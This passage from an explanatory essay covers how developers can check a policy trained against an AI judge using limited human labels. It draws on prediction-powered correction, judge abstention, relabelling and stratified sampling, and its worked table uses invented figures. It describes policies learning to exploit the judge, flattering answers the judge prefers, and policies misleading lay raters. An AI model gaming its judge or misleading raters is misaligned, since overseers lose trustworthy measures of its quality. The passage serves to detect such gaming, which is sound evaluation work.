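where $T$ is the number of answers, $J_t$ and $H_t$ are the judge's score and the human score, and $\xi_t$ is 1 if a person labelled the answer and 0 if not. An answer with a 10% chance of human review has its correction multiplied by ten when it is reviewed, to represent the similar answers that nobody looked at. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. With yes-or-no scores, answers that the judge gets wrong 36% of the time should therefore go to people twice as often as answers that it gets wrong 9% of the time.

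Every answer must have a nonzero probability of being sent to people for labeling. If the developer never sends the answers about which the judge is confident, the judge's confident mistakes stay in the estimate, and training on that judge encourages the policy to produce answers that cause them.

The method needed only about 40% of the usual budget to estimate, to within about 5 points, how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. But the expensive rater in that test was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one had been trained to predict its verdicts. On a question-answering task with real human labels, choosing cases by the judge's uncertainty did little better than choosing them at random, because the judge's uncertainty didn't vary much. An ideal version that chose cases based on where the judge was actually wrong would often have done far better. A weak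 judge's uncertainty estimates are likely to be poor as well.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let an AI judge abstain when its confidence was low. They used 500 human-labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold above which the judge should agree with people at a chosen rate. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, their judges gave a verdict on 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated trials. Cases below a judge's threshold went to a stronger judge, from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. A developer who already uses the best available judge would have to send low-confidence cases to people.

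The guarantee also covers only new cases that resemble the 500, and a trained policy's answers may not resemble them. Dropping the cases on which the judge abstains can also inflate the policy's score. If the policy is right on 95% of the half that the judge labels and on 60% of the half on which it abstains, leaving out the second half gives a measured score of 95% when the true score is 77.5%.

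People can also correct the training labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, fitted a reward model to a judge's labels and looked for pairs of answers where the reward model disagreed with the label it had learned from. People relabelled some of these pairs, and the researchers repeated the process with a new reward model. This matched the accuracy of fully human labels with 6% to 7% of the human work. However, the method relies on the judge's mistakes being inconsistent with its other labels. If a judge always prefers flattering answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, so it agrees with those labels and people never check them.

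### A sampling plan

Suppose a developer can afford 600 human comparisons between the trained policy and the model it started from. The developer should use prompts that played no part in training the policy, tuning the judge or choosing between saved copies of the policy. If ten copies are equally good and the developer measures each on its own 600 comparisons, the highest-scoring copy's win rate will look about three percentage points better than it is. The developer should therefore choose the copy first and then measure it on new prompts. If the choice itself requires human comparisons, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version of PPI for ranking several models when earlier verdicts determine which two models people compare next.

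Both models answer several thousand fresh prompts. The training judge and a judge from another model family score all the pairs, and the developer sorts them into three groups. The first contains the 5% of pairs in which the training judge gives the trained policy its highest scores, since exploitation of the judge is most likely there. The second contains the remaining pairs on which the two judges disagree, and the third contains everything else. People then label a random sample from each group, without knowing which model wrote which answer. With invented results:

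| Group | Share of all pairs | Pairs that people label | How often people prefer the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest judge scores | 5% | 100 | 30% |
| The two judges disagree | 15% | 100 | 50% |
| Everything else | 80% | 400 | 70% |

The developer has to weight each group's result by its share of all pairs, which gives 0.05 × 30 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.80 × 70 = 65%. A plain average of the 600 labels would give 60%. The margin of error is about 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for 600 pairs chosen at random, but the developer gets 100 labels on the highest-scoring answers instead of about 30. In this example, those 100 labels show that people mostly dislike the answers the judge scores highest, even though the policy has improved overall.

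One rating on each of 600 pairs gives a more precise average than three ratings on each of 200. Repeat ratings on a few dozen pairs are still useful for measuring how much people disagree. The developer can also apply tuned PPI within each group, though this will probably save few labels.

Some answers need expert raters, because lay raters can tell whether a condolence letter is kind but not whether a lease qualifies for simpler accounting. A trained policy may also have learned to mislead lay raters. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap rater, including crowdworkers. If lay raters are less accurate than the policy on a subject, adding their labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. The developer can have experts relabel about 50 randomly chosen pairs from the lay raters in each technical subject. If the experts often disagree with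 the lay raters, the lay labels should be treated like an AI judge's and corrected using the experts' labels.

### When people cannot tell either

PPI corrects the judge towards the human labels, so if the experts are wrong too, the corrected figure estimates what experts accept rather than what is true. The developer then needs evidence that doesn't depend on a person's reading of the answer.

Researchers can sometimes find out later whether an answer was right, for example by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true or by testing a proposed protein in a laboratory. These results come too late to guide the current round of training, but they can show how often experts' earlier verdicts were right. Parts of an answer may also be checkable now, such as whether the cited papers exist and whether the code runs.

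When no later outcome will show whether an answer was right, the developer can measure how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose someone hides one serious error in each of 50 good answers, and the reviewers find 30 of the errors. The same reviewers find serious errors in 12% of the trained model's answers. If they miss real errors as often as planted ones and raise no false alarms, the real rate is about 12/0.6, or 20%. It may well be higher, because training against a judge tends to leave the errors that are hard to see, and a person planting errors may choose more obvious ones. If critiques from another model help the reviewers find 45 of the 50 planted errors, they should also have such critiques when they review the trained model's answers.

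If the experts find hardly any of the planted errors, their approval is not evidence that the answers are correct. The developer can still report that experts preferred the trained policy, but not that it gives better answers on that subject. It is more cautious to remove prompts on that subject from the part of training that uses the judge, because nobody could tell whether the policy was learning to exploit the judge on them.
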